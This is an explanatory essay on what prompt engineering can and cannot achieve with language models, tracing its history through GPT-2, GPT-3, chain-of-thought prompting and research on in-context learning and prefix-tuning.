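# The limits of prompt engineering as a way to get the best work from language models

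## What is prompt engineering, and what does it assume?

Prompt engineering is the practice of improving a language model's output by changing the text it receives, called the prompt. Language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they respond to text with more text. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes prompt engineering as a loop in which someone runs a prompt on test cases, evaluates the answers, modifies the prompt and runs it again. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) adds the condition that prompt engineering steers the model without changing its internal parameters.

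Prompt engineering is appealing because anyone who can write a paragraph can rewrite a prompt, whereas retraining a model takes data, computing power and specialist staff. But someone who rewrites a prompt after a bad answer assumes that the prompt was at fault and that a better one would have got better work. This assumption is often correct, though how often depends on what a language model is and on what people mean by "the prompt".

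### How a language model produces text

The mathematician Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, defines a language model as a function. Its input is the context, a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). Its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | context; weights)

Suppose a page of a Harry Potter novel breaks off after the words "how to", when Harry is looking for magical objects that he must destroy. In Kontorovich's illustration, the function might assign "destroy" a probability of 20%, "find" 7% and "sandwich" 0.003%. The function outputs only these probabilities. Separate software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the function on the whole sequence again, until it picks a special token that means stop.

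The software usually picks each token at random using these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales them to sum to one. At temperature 1 nothing changes, and "destroy" is about 2.9 times as likely as "find". At 0.5 it is about 8.2 times as likely, and at 2 only about 1.7 times. Each chosen token becomes part of the context for every later one, so a small early difference can lead two runs of the same prompt to quite different answers. When someone compares two prompts by running each once, the difference between the answers is therefore partly due to chance.

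The weights in the formula are the model's parameters, billions of numbers that determine which probabilities each context produces. Developers set them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pretraining, the model predicts text from an immense collection, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each error. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it to do so, using examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or, where one exists, from an automatic check, as in mathematics or programming.

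This last kind of training produces reasoning models. They write out intermediate steps before the answer without being asked, which uses more computation on each question. Many have an effort setting, separate from the prompt, that controls how much computation they use. To compare models or prompts, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The score is usually the percentage of tasks done correctly.

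A language model's weights stay fixed when people use it after training (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026). As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt*, this means the model has no memory from one call to the next, and chat software creates the appearance of a continuous conversation by resending the earlier messages on every turn. The model can use only what training has put into its weights and what is in the context.

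### Wording, specification and context

"The prompt" can mean any of three things, and a good deal of disagreement about prompting comes from people who are discussing different ones.

The context is everything the model receives before it writes: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the request. Schulhoff and colleagues prefer to avoid the word because some writers use it only for background information, but there is no good substitute for the wider sense. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls the work of choosing this material "context engineering".

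The specification is the part of the context that describes what the user wants. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to check that an answer accomplishes it. "Solve x³ − x = 0" serves as both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation, but "write a good summary" describes neither the task nor the check very well. Solved examples in a prompt are also part of the specification, since they show what a right answer looks like.

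Wording is how a specification is phrased and laid out. Two versions differ only in wording if careful readers would understand the same task from both. An edit that would lead a careful reader to do something different changes the specification itself, even if it affects only a word or two.

Summarising a contract shows how these differ. Google's *Summarize a legal document* gives a sample prompt for a consulting agreement and sample output. The agreement renews for another year unless one party gives notice at least 60 days before the term ends. Section 4.6 lets the supplier raise its rates by at most 5% in any twelve months. A note in Exhibit B, a separate attachment, makes rates subject to annual adjustment in line with the supplier's current published rate card. The two provisions conflict, and the agreement does not specify which one controls.

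Suppose an office manager at the customer's firm types "List every deadline in this agreement, with its section number", and the answer includes the 60-day notice. A colleague types "Deadlines in this agreement (all of them, with section numbers)", and the answer leaves the notice out. The two requests mean the same thing, so the difference came from the wording if it persists over many runs, and from random sampling if it comes and goes.

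If she had typed only "Summarise this contract", a summary without the notice deadline would have been disappointing, but hardly an error. Anthropic's *Legal summarization*, a guide for developers, explains that no document has a single correct summary, and recommends listing the details to extract. For a sublease, those are the parties, the property, the term and rent, the responsibilities, the consents and notices, and the special provisions. Adding such a list changes the specification, but people commonly call it "better wording", which makes wording look more powerful than it is.

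Now suppose she attaches the agreement and forgets Exhibit B. The summary reports a 5% cap on rate rises, which is correct based on the attached pages. Rephrasing the prompt won't reveal the conflict between the agreement and the exhibit, because the model never received the exhibit and couldn't have learned the terms of a private contract in training. The best she can hope for is a line noting that section 4.6 refers to a missing exhibit, which a good specification can request.

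Finally, she attaches everything and sends the same carefully written request to two models. One compares section 4.6 with the note in Exhibit B and flags the conflict. The other reports the cap but omits the note. Both had the same context, so if this happens repeatedly, the difference comes from the models. Anthropic's guide treats the choice of model as a decision separate from the prompt. It recommends Claude Opus 5.5 when accuracy matters most and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when cost does, estimating that a thousand long subleases would cost $556 to summarize with Opus and about $62 with Haiku. It also estimates that Opus will generate about 6,200 tokens per summary, including reasoning, and Haiku 3,100. More tokens don't necessarily produce a better summary, but Opus does twice as much processing before anyone edits the prompt. The guide also lists fine-tuning, which is further training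 on corrected summaries, as another way to improve results.

### What a model can do and what it does when asked

The second model failed to spot the conflict on that occasion, with that request, but this doesn't show that it can't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is the underlying ability, and performance, which is how the ability comes out on a particular occasion, under particular constraints. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the question's phrasing confused her. A language model may likewise fail because of the prompt's format, or because the test demands an answer in a form the model does not reliably produce. Nor does one success establish an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) builds the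 same distinction into its account of what an evaluation measures.

Because models answer at random from a distribution, the distinction can take a numerical form. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) starts with p, the probability that a model answers a given question correctly in one attempt. The average of p over a set of questions is the model's accuracy. The probability of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

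1 − (1 − p)^k

and the paper uses the average of this quantity as its measure of capability. If a model flags the rate conflict one time in five, a single attempt will probably miss it, yet ten attempts will include at least one success about 89% of the time. If it flags the conflict one time in a thousand, ten attempts raise the chance only to 1%. The paper counts a question as within a model's range when p exceeds a small threshold, typically somewhere between one in a hundred and one in a thousand.

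This notion of capability is generous, because somebody still has to recognise the good answer among the ten. A solution specification helps with this, but an office manager who could reliably recognise a good summary might not need it. In the formula, a better prompt is supposed to raise p, so that the model usually produces an answer it could already produce.

Closing the gap between a model's ability and its performance is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, uses the term for methods ranging from carefully crafted prompts to giving the model external tools. Prompting is therefore one of several elicitation methods, and the gap can have several causes. The request may be unclear, or the model may have a disposition, a tendency in how it works, that keeps its performance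 below its ability. For example, a model that is able to compare every clause of a contract with every exhibit may still tend to stop after the main agreement.

### The fixed-model assumption

The view that differences in output come from how the user specified the task, because the model's way of working is constant, can go by the name of the fixed-model assumption. It bundles together three claims:

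- (a) The weights do not change during use.
- (b) Nothing but the task specification alters how well the model works on a task.
- (c) A prompt that suits one model suits the next.

People hold (b) more as a working habit than as a doctrine. Stoica and colleagues come fairly close to it. They list well-known failures of deployed systems, including a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a recent model for $1, and propose fixes that are mostly better specifications, in this case rules for what counts as a valid offer. They also hold that a less ambiguous statement of the task makes a correct output more likely. But their position is broader than (b), because they also count the reward signals used in training as specifications, and those do change the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states the idea even more plainly: "The more precisely you explain what you want, the better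 the result." Yet its *Prompt engineering overview* warns that prompting is not the best remedy for every failure.

Claim (a) is true of ordinary use. The main qualification is that it concerns a model, and most people use a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers also keep updating their systems after release, often with further fine-tuning. The weights stay fixed while the model writes an answer, but a product may use different weights in June than it did in March, even if its name hasn't changed.

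A language model's output depends on its weights, the entire context, and settings such as temperature and effort. The request is only one part of the context, so other things can still vary when the model is constant. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula can stay the same while its result changes with the cells it refers to. Knowing that the weights are fixed doesn't tell us which inputs matter.

Taken literally, (b) already looks false, since the missing Exhibit B made the summary worse while the statement of what was wanted stayed the same. A defender can reasonably reply that supplying the materials is part of setting the task. The narrower claim worth debating is that, given the same model, materials, tools and settings, only the specification affects the quality of the work. An experimenter could test this by holding all of those and the specification constant while changing something else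 in the context, such as the earlier conversation or a remark about how to work that doesn't change the task. If quality varies more than it does between repeated runs of one prompt, the narrower claim is false too. The computation and tools it sets aside need a separate test, since they also matter to a user who wants the best work.

Claim (c) is about two models, which are different functions, so a fact about one model's weights can't establish it. Developers train their models on similar text by similar methods, which gives us decent reason to expect that much of what works on one will work on another, but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic publishes separate prompting guides for individual Claude models. It advises developers to treat a technique tied to a named model as measured only on that model, and to test it again before using it on others. This is a vendor's advice about its own products,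 and it doesn't measure how large the differences between models are.

One of (b) and (c) can also be true without the other. Each model might respond only to the specification, while the specification that gets the best work differs between models. Testing (c) means keeping the prompt, changing the model and looking for two results. The old prompt may stop working, which people tend to notice. Or it may work about as well as before even though another prompt would now do better, which people can only discover by trying other prompts.

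## How did finding the right words become the standard method?

Before 2019, the usual way to make a language system do a new task was to collect thousands of examples and train a model on them. Within a few years, employers were paying people to write prompts instead. The change began with models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and much of the early craft of prompt writing makes sense only for those models.

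### Tasks hidden in ordinary text

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the text of about eight million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues suspected that this might be enough for a model to learn other tasks, because web pages contain examples of people doing them. One page quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it somewhat better in French, "parfum". A model that learns to predict the last word has learned a little translation, even though nobody labelled the page as a translation exercise.

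A system built for one task estimates P(output | input). A general system needs P(output | input, task), and the task can be written as text, so a user can put it in the context. To get summaries of news articles from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after each article, short for "too long; didn't read", which people online often write just before a summary. The researchers let the model continue for 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences.

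They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-2 averaged 21.40 with the hint and 15.03 without it. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the best purpose-built system scored 32.75. The hint clearly helped, but it only brought GPT-2 level with picking sentences at random. This was good evidence that a few characters could switch on a behaviour, but not that the behaviour was useful yet.

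In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a model more than a hundred times larger, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They gave it a description of the task alone (zero-shot), the description with one solved example (one-shot), or the description with as many examples as would fit in the context, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3's weights were the same in all three conditions, which differed only in the text it was given.

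GPT-3 did less well on other tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. But few-shot prompting needed a few dozen examples per task, while fine-tuning typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled ones. Outsiders also had little choice, because they used GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, called fine-tuning it "extremely limited" by the company's quotas. For these users the weights were fixed and the prompt was almost the only thing they could change, so it isn't surprising that they got into the habit of looking for the fault there.

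### Why base models rewarded the right phrasing

A base model, which has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, continues a request as if it were part of a document. *The Evolution of Prompts*, a first-person account by an early OpenAI employee whom colleagues called "the prompt whisperer", describes how such a model might follow "Write me a story" with "No, write it yourself", a plausible next line in a forum thread. Someone who wanted an explanation of quartz got better results by writing the opening of a science-journal article on its properties and letting the model continue. Explanations were also smarter and more detailed when the prompt described a head of chemistry at Stanford explaining the subject to students.

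Reynolds and McDonell (2021) generalized this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. A base model's probabilities cover all the ways that anyone might continue a text, not just how one helpful person would. A good prompt therefore has to make unwanted continuations implausible as well as allow the wanted one. "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence does this badly, because a second French sentence could plausibly come next. Putting "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it makes continuations other than a translation much less plausible.

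They tried this on two smaller versions of GPT-3, scoring translations with BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference. On Curie, ten examples in OpenAI's format scored 27.9, while the two labels and a colon, with no examples, scored 33.3. On the smaller Babbage, the ten examples scored higher, 25.1 against 23.5. A different prompt, which included the words "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase", beat the ten examples on both versions.

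This experiment was small, with one task and two models. OpenAI's own paper had reported 38.3 with 64 examples for a model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie's size, and they were unable to rerun that condition. The experiment therefore doesn't show that examples are useless, but it does support their account of what the examples do. A handful of sentence pairs can't teach a model French, so it must have learned French in pretraining, and the examples mostly indicate which of its many abilities the user wants. Reynolds and McDonell called this "task location". When the zero-shot prompt failed, GPT-3 often hadn't attempted a translation. It had written more French, or a row of underscores like the blanks on a worksheet.

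In a 2021 paper, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell called the craft "prompt programming" and looked forward to a time when anyone fluent in a natural language could be a programmer. One of their techniques was to add "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," so that the model would work through a problem before committing to an answer. A model that has to give its answer in the first token must compute it in a single forward pass, without writing out any intermediate steps. In their example, they asked GPT-3 for the value of f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x. It wrote out steps but arrived at 27 instead of the correct answer, 81.

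### Asking for the working

The following year, two groups put numbers on this idea, and the numbers were large. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the few-shot format but changed what the examples contained. An ordinary example gives a question about a man with five tennis balls who buys two cans of three, followed by the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought version, the answer first explains that two cans of three make six balls, and that five and six make eleven. The researchers wrote eight such examples and used them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics word problems. These are its scores from 2022, in per cent:

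| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters (Google) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion (Google) | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made small models perform worse, because they produced fluent but illogical reasoning and based their answers on it. It also helped little on easy problems. On a set of problems that each need a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without it.

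Wei and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the method improved the results, using LaMDA. The model scored 5.4% when asked to write only the equation before the answer. It scored 6.4% when asked to write a row of dots as long as the equation, to allow extra computation without any reasoning, and 6.1% when asked to put the reasoning after the answer. These scores were all about the same as the 6.5% baseline. The score rose to 14.3% only when the model wrote the steps in words before the answer.

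PaLM's 56.9% narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its solutions. But PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3, so its lead can't be credited to prompting alone. When GPT-3 was prompted with the same eight examples, it reached 46.9%, well short of the record.

The choice of words still mattered, and results differed enough between writers to make prompt engineering look like a skill. On a task about tracking coin flips, one co-author's examples produced 99.6% accuracy and another's 71.4%, against 50% without reasoning. In an early trial, two co-authors could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

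Then Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step." at the start of the model's answer, let it write, and then fed the result back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to extract a number. On a GPT-3 model called text-davinci-002, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, it rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. PaLM improved by similar amounts. A fine-tuned GPT-3 without the checking model had scored 33% on GSM8K, so adding one sentence apparently worked better than fine-tuning, although the two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.

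Kojima and colleagues then compared sixteen sentences on MultiArith. Some of them were:

| Added text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| (nothing) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

"First," did nearly as well as the winner, though it gives almost no instruction. This fits the idea that the model is continuing a document, since text that starts with "First," usually goes on to a second step. But text-davinci-002 had already been instruction-tuned, so a good opening was still useful beyond the base models that had needed one.

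Some of the gains were smaller than they look. On a coin-flip task with two possible answers, the sentence appeared to raise accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. But 12.8% is far below guessing, which suggests that the baseline prompt often failed to get a usable answer out of the model. When the researchers asked for the answer with the words "The answer is", accuracy rose from 53.8% to 87.8%, which is still a big gain but less than half the size. On two sets of commonsense questions the sentence generally didn't help, and on one of them it lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points.

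The MultiArith result also bears on the narrower version of claim (b), that only the specification matters when all else is equal. The arithmetic problem was the same, and the added sentence concerned how to solve it. Random variation between runs can't explain the difference, because the software always chose the most probable token. A defender of the claim could count the method as part of the specification, or point out that a longer answer uses more computation. Both replies are fair, but they weaken the claim somewhat, because even without the added sentence the user had stated the problem completely, and the model still performed well below its ability.

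Kojima and colleagues concluded that researchers should explore what a model can already do with a plain prompt before they build training sets or write examples. This was sensible advice for a 2022 model, regardless of how well such prompts work on today's reasoning models.

### Early doubts

Meanwhile, other researchers were asking whether prompts worked for the reasons people gave. The common view was that a prompt helps a model the way instructions help a person. Webson and Pavlick reasoned that, if so, good instructions should work better than bad ones. They tested this on textual entailment, in which the model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the statements. Some were sensible ("Are we justified in saying that…?"), while others described a different task, such as checking grammar or spotting sports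 news. Some were irrelevant, including a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and some added no words at all.

Given a few examples to learn from, every model tested, from one with 235 million parameters up to GPT-3, did as well with irrelevant templates as with sensible ones. Most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading template, but GPT-3 showed no practical difference. Models did much worse with no template text at all than with any of these templates.

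This evidence has an important limit. Except with GPT-3, "learning from examples" here meant updating the model's weights on between 4 and 256 examples, so the experiment mostly measured how quickly a model trains with a given template. The zero-shot results, which involve no such training, are closer to an office worker typing a request, and they support the common view more. T0++, the model with the broadest instruction tuning, did better on average with sensible templates than with any other kind. Even so, it scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that was judging grammar would have scored 52.7%.

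Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person doing so well with such instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), a follow-up with the same set-up, points out that this comparison depends on an assumption about how people read prompts. Someone given two statements, an irrelevant remark about fish stock and a choice of "yes" or "no" might also guess what the examiner wants.

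Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran a similar test on few-shot examples. They tested six language models, each with two methods of reading off an answer, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples with correct labels. The researchers then replaced every label with one drawn at random from the permitted set, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, much less than would be expected if models learn the task from the examples, and the randomly labelled examples still helped a good deal compared with having none.

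Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are available and how the two are laid out together. This is close to Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location, and it is based on far more data than their translation test.

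A model may well already know how to do this kind of classification, but the content of examples can matter for other tasks. When Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from a commonsense quiz and then tested it on arithmetic, it scored 27.0%. With worked arithmetic examples, it scored 88.2%. They also compared sentences added to the prompt and found that irrelevant and misleading ones didn't help, unlike in Webson and Pavlick's experiment. The results probably differ because two statements and a yes-or-no choice are enough to show what the task is, whereas a bare arithmetic question doesn't prompt the model to show its working.

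All of this undermined people's explanations for the gains, but not the gains themselves. Someone who rewrites an instruction and gets a better answer has learned that the new text works, but she may be wrong about why, and a wrong explanation is a poor guide to writing the next prompt.

### The prompt engineer and the change of name

OpenAI's "prompt whisperer" officially worked on "creative applications" and attributes the nickname to having been the only person with time to experiment. Prompting soon became a job. *Taming the Genie* (2025), an article from the University of Southern California, describes the prompt engineer as someone who designs precise inputs for AI models. It puts entry-level pay in the United States at around six figures, with no formal degree required. The role was already in doubt by then. The article compares it to that of the internet researcher some thirty years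 ago. Professionals needed these researchers because early search engines required Boolean operators, but stopped needing them when searching became easy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted something like this in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He told the investor Reid Hoffman that he didn't think people would still be doing prompt engineering in five years, because they would just tell the computer what they wanted. The five years end in September 2027, and Anthropic still publishes prompting guides for its current models, so the forecast hasn't come true yet. But the part about plain language has held up well, because instruction tuning removed the need to disguise a request as the opening of a journal article.

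Others expected wording to matter less and specification to matter more. In "AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future", published in *Harvard Business Review* in June 2023, the business scholar Oguz Acar argued that the lasting skill was problem formulation, which means working out what the problem is, breaking it into parts and setting its constraints. *The Evolution of Prompts* similarly advises users of current models to describe the finished product and how to judge it, and to leave the method to the model. A request for a game, for example, might require that a beginner can understand the rules within two minutes.

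Dina Genkina's 2024 report in *IEEE Spectrum*, "AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead", gave a different reason for the decline: software that searched for prompts automatically could beat people who wrote them by hand. This threatens the job of prompt engineer but not the practice, since the software still searches for better wording.

In 2025 the term "prompt engineering" began to give way to "context engineering", partly, as USC explains, because of the problem that the missing Exhibit B illustrated. Context engineers therefore focus on what else the model receives, such as documents retrieved from a database, the conversation history and summaries that keep only the relevant parts. After a bad answer, they check more of the input than prompt engineers did, but they still start by assuming that the fault lies in the input.

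## Why does wording change an answer, and what can it not change?

Reynolds and McDonell suggested that a prompt mostly points to a task the model has already learned. Later the same year, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) put this idea into mathematical form. In the paper's example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt never states that the task is about nationality. Short biographies online often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that predicts such pages well has to infer the kind of page from its first few words. The prompt looks much more like a biography than a recipe, even though biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

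### The prompt as evidence

On this account, a prompt is evidence about which task produced it. The prediction is an average over the tasks in the training data, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

The sum runs over tasks. The second line is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. P(task) is how common the task was in training, and P(prompt | task) is how likely that task was to produce exactly this prompt. As a prompt gets longer and more distinctive, one task usually gets nearly all the probability.

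*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains why training should lead a language model to this formula even though nobody programs it in. For each token in the text, pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the text comes from many different tasks, and the model has to infer which one it is facing, then the weighted average has the lowest expected penalty of any predictor. A network with enough capacity and training should therefore end up close to that average, whatever its internal mechanism.

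The formula also gives a reason why wording matters, because P(prompt | task) depends on the exact text. Consider two phrasings of a request for a list of deadlines that a person would read as the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contained equally many careful and careless lists, and that 90% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones were complete. If the first phrasing appears ten times as often before careful lists as before careless ones, the careful lists get 10/11 of the weight, and the model's list is complete about 85% of the time. If the second phrasing appears equally often before both, the model's list is complete 65% of the time.

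So "task" in the formula covers the instruction and anything else about a document that helps predict the rest, such as the writer's expertise. That would explain why GPT-3-era prompts worked better when they mentioned a Stanford head of chemistry. This is a problem for the narrower version of claim (b), since a cue about the writer can change the quality of the work without changing what the user wants. Instruction tuning should weaken the effect of such cues, because it rewards good answers to plainly worded requests, but the theory doesn't predict by how much.

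Xie and colleagues tested their account on small models trained on an artificial language, in which every document came from one of five hidden sources. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with the length of each example. Length helps because the inputs, as well as the labels, carry evidence about the task. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples with random labels still help. Extra examples made no difference when all the training documents came from a single source. The models also failed to learn from the examples when the prompts came from sources that were not in the training data.

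### Two familiar coins and an unfamiliar one

Coin flips illustrate that last failure. Suppose we train a predictor on sequences of flips, where half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. We then prompt the predictor with HHH and ask for the probability that the next flip is heads.

The 70% coin produces HHH with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and the 30% coin with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The weight on the 70% coin is therefore 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93, and the forecast is 0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.67. After ten heads in a row, the forecast is 0.6999.

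The predictor's forecast can never go above 0.70, because an average can't exceed its largest member. If the flips come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a typical prompt might have nine heads and one tail. This is good evidence for a 90% coin, but the predictor can only mix the two coins it was trained on, so its forecast stays just below 0.70. No other run of flips would get it past that limit, but retraining would. If a third of the training sequences came from a 90% coin, the forecast would be 0.82 after HHH and 0.90 after twenty heads.

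Genewein and colleagues ran a richer version on real networks, a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) and an LSTM (an older design). They trained both on coins of every possible bias, so a long enough prompt can pick out any single coin. The ideal forecast for heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, the prompt TTT gives the ideal predictor the right forecast, 1/5, but one more head moves it to 2/6, or 0.33. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads also gives 0.20, and one more head moves it only to 0.21. A short prompt can thus produce the right first forecast without settling the coin's bias. The researchers tried every possible prompt of six flips, and even the best one fell short of ideal performance.

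Their next target was a mixture in which each sequence came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, with equal chance. Both coins were within the range of the training data, yet no prompt worked. The predictor starts by giving every bias equal probability, and any run of flips concentrates that probability around one value, so no prompt can split it between two values with nothing in between. Changing the weights did reach the ideal, both with full fine-tuning and, on the transformer, with LoRA, a method that needs less compute and trains a small addition to the weights. A prompt may therefore fail even when training has covered every part of the task.

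### What a prefix does to attention

Coin predictors are an idealisation. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines what a prompt can do to a transformer's internal computation. It studies prefixes, meaning anything that comes before the user's material. A prefix can be ordinary text, or it can be learned vectors that correspond to no words, placed either at the input (a soft prompt) or at every layer of the network (prefix-tuning). *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the last of these, ranks text as the least expressive and prefixes at every layer as the most, so any limit on prefixes at every layer also applies to text.

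The key operation in a transformer is attention. At each position, the layer scores the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. A prefix adds new positions, which take some share α of the weight. All the other weights shrink by the same factor:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α)

Suppose "tomato" gave a weight of 0.6 to "salad" and 0.3 to "knife". If a prefix takes half the weight, these become 0.3 and 0.15, and "salad" still gets twice as much as "knife". With a prefix of one vector, the layer's output is

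α × (the prefix's vector) + (1 − α) × (the old output)

so the prefix pulls the output in a direction that doesn't depend on the material. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves.

Petrov and colleagues built tiny transformers to test whether this matters. They trained one to sort ten digits into ascending order, with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted them into descending order with 85% accuracy. The best prefix they could train scored 0% on descending order, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first. However, the fine-tuned model scored 0% on ascending order, whereas removing a prefix restores the original model.

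Petrov and colleagues trained another model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted, and the model scored about 25% on each. With a suitable prefix, it scored between 90% and 98% on any one of them. They think the model works on all four tasks in parallel and a later part of the network picks one, so a prefix can select a task just by shifting the model's activations in a fixed direction.

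A larger model with the same training could also combine skills. It hadn't been trained to sort digits and then add one, but a prefix got it to 93% on that task. With a prefix, it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires counting. That task isn't hard for a transformer, since LoRA got a four-layer model with the same training to 92%, while a prefix with exactly as many trainable numbers got it to 0%.

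It is less clear how much of this carries over to large language models. The result about relative weights holds only within one layer. Petrov and colleagues show, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates, that a prefix changes what the layer passes on, which can change the attention in later layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes change attention patterns a great deal in real language models, and concluded that some other cause must explain why prefix-tuning often does badly there. Petrov and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems. They wrote in their 2023 abstract that prompts and prefixes "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, but Genewein and colleagues quote a later version with "may not be able to". The later wording seems about right, because a model trained on a large part of the internet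 has many more skills to combine than one trained on four simple operations on digits.

### A transformer that can run any program

A result by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) seems to contradict this. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt can't contain all the answers, because it is finite and the function can have infinitely many inputs.

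The prompt contains a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a small instruction set for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones: move left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. They chose the transformer's weights by hand so that it executes such programs. The transformer writes each step into its output, reads the earlier steps back to work out the state of the tapes, and continues until it halts. Without these written steps, transformers can't even compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which real hardware doesn't provide.

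Qiu and colleagues' proof is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' sorting experiment. The proof shows that there is some transformer for which every computable function has a prompt, whereas the experiment concerns one given set of trained weights, for which some tasks have no prefix. A prompt that works for one transformer may therefore have no equivalent for another. Petrov and colleagues found the same contrast themselves. With hand-picked weights, one learned vector can make a transformer give any chosen reply to each possible input token, because the vector serves as a look-up table for the replies, but pretraining doesn't normally produce networks like that.

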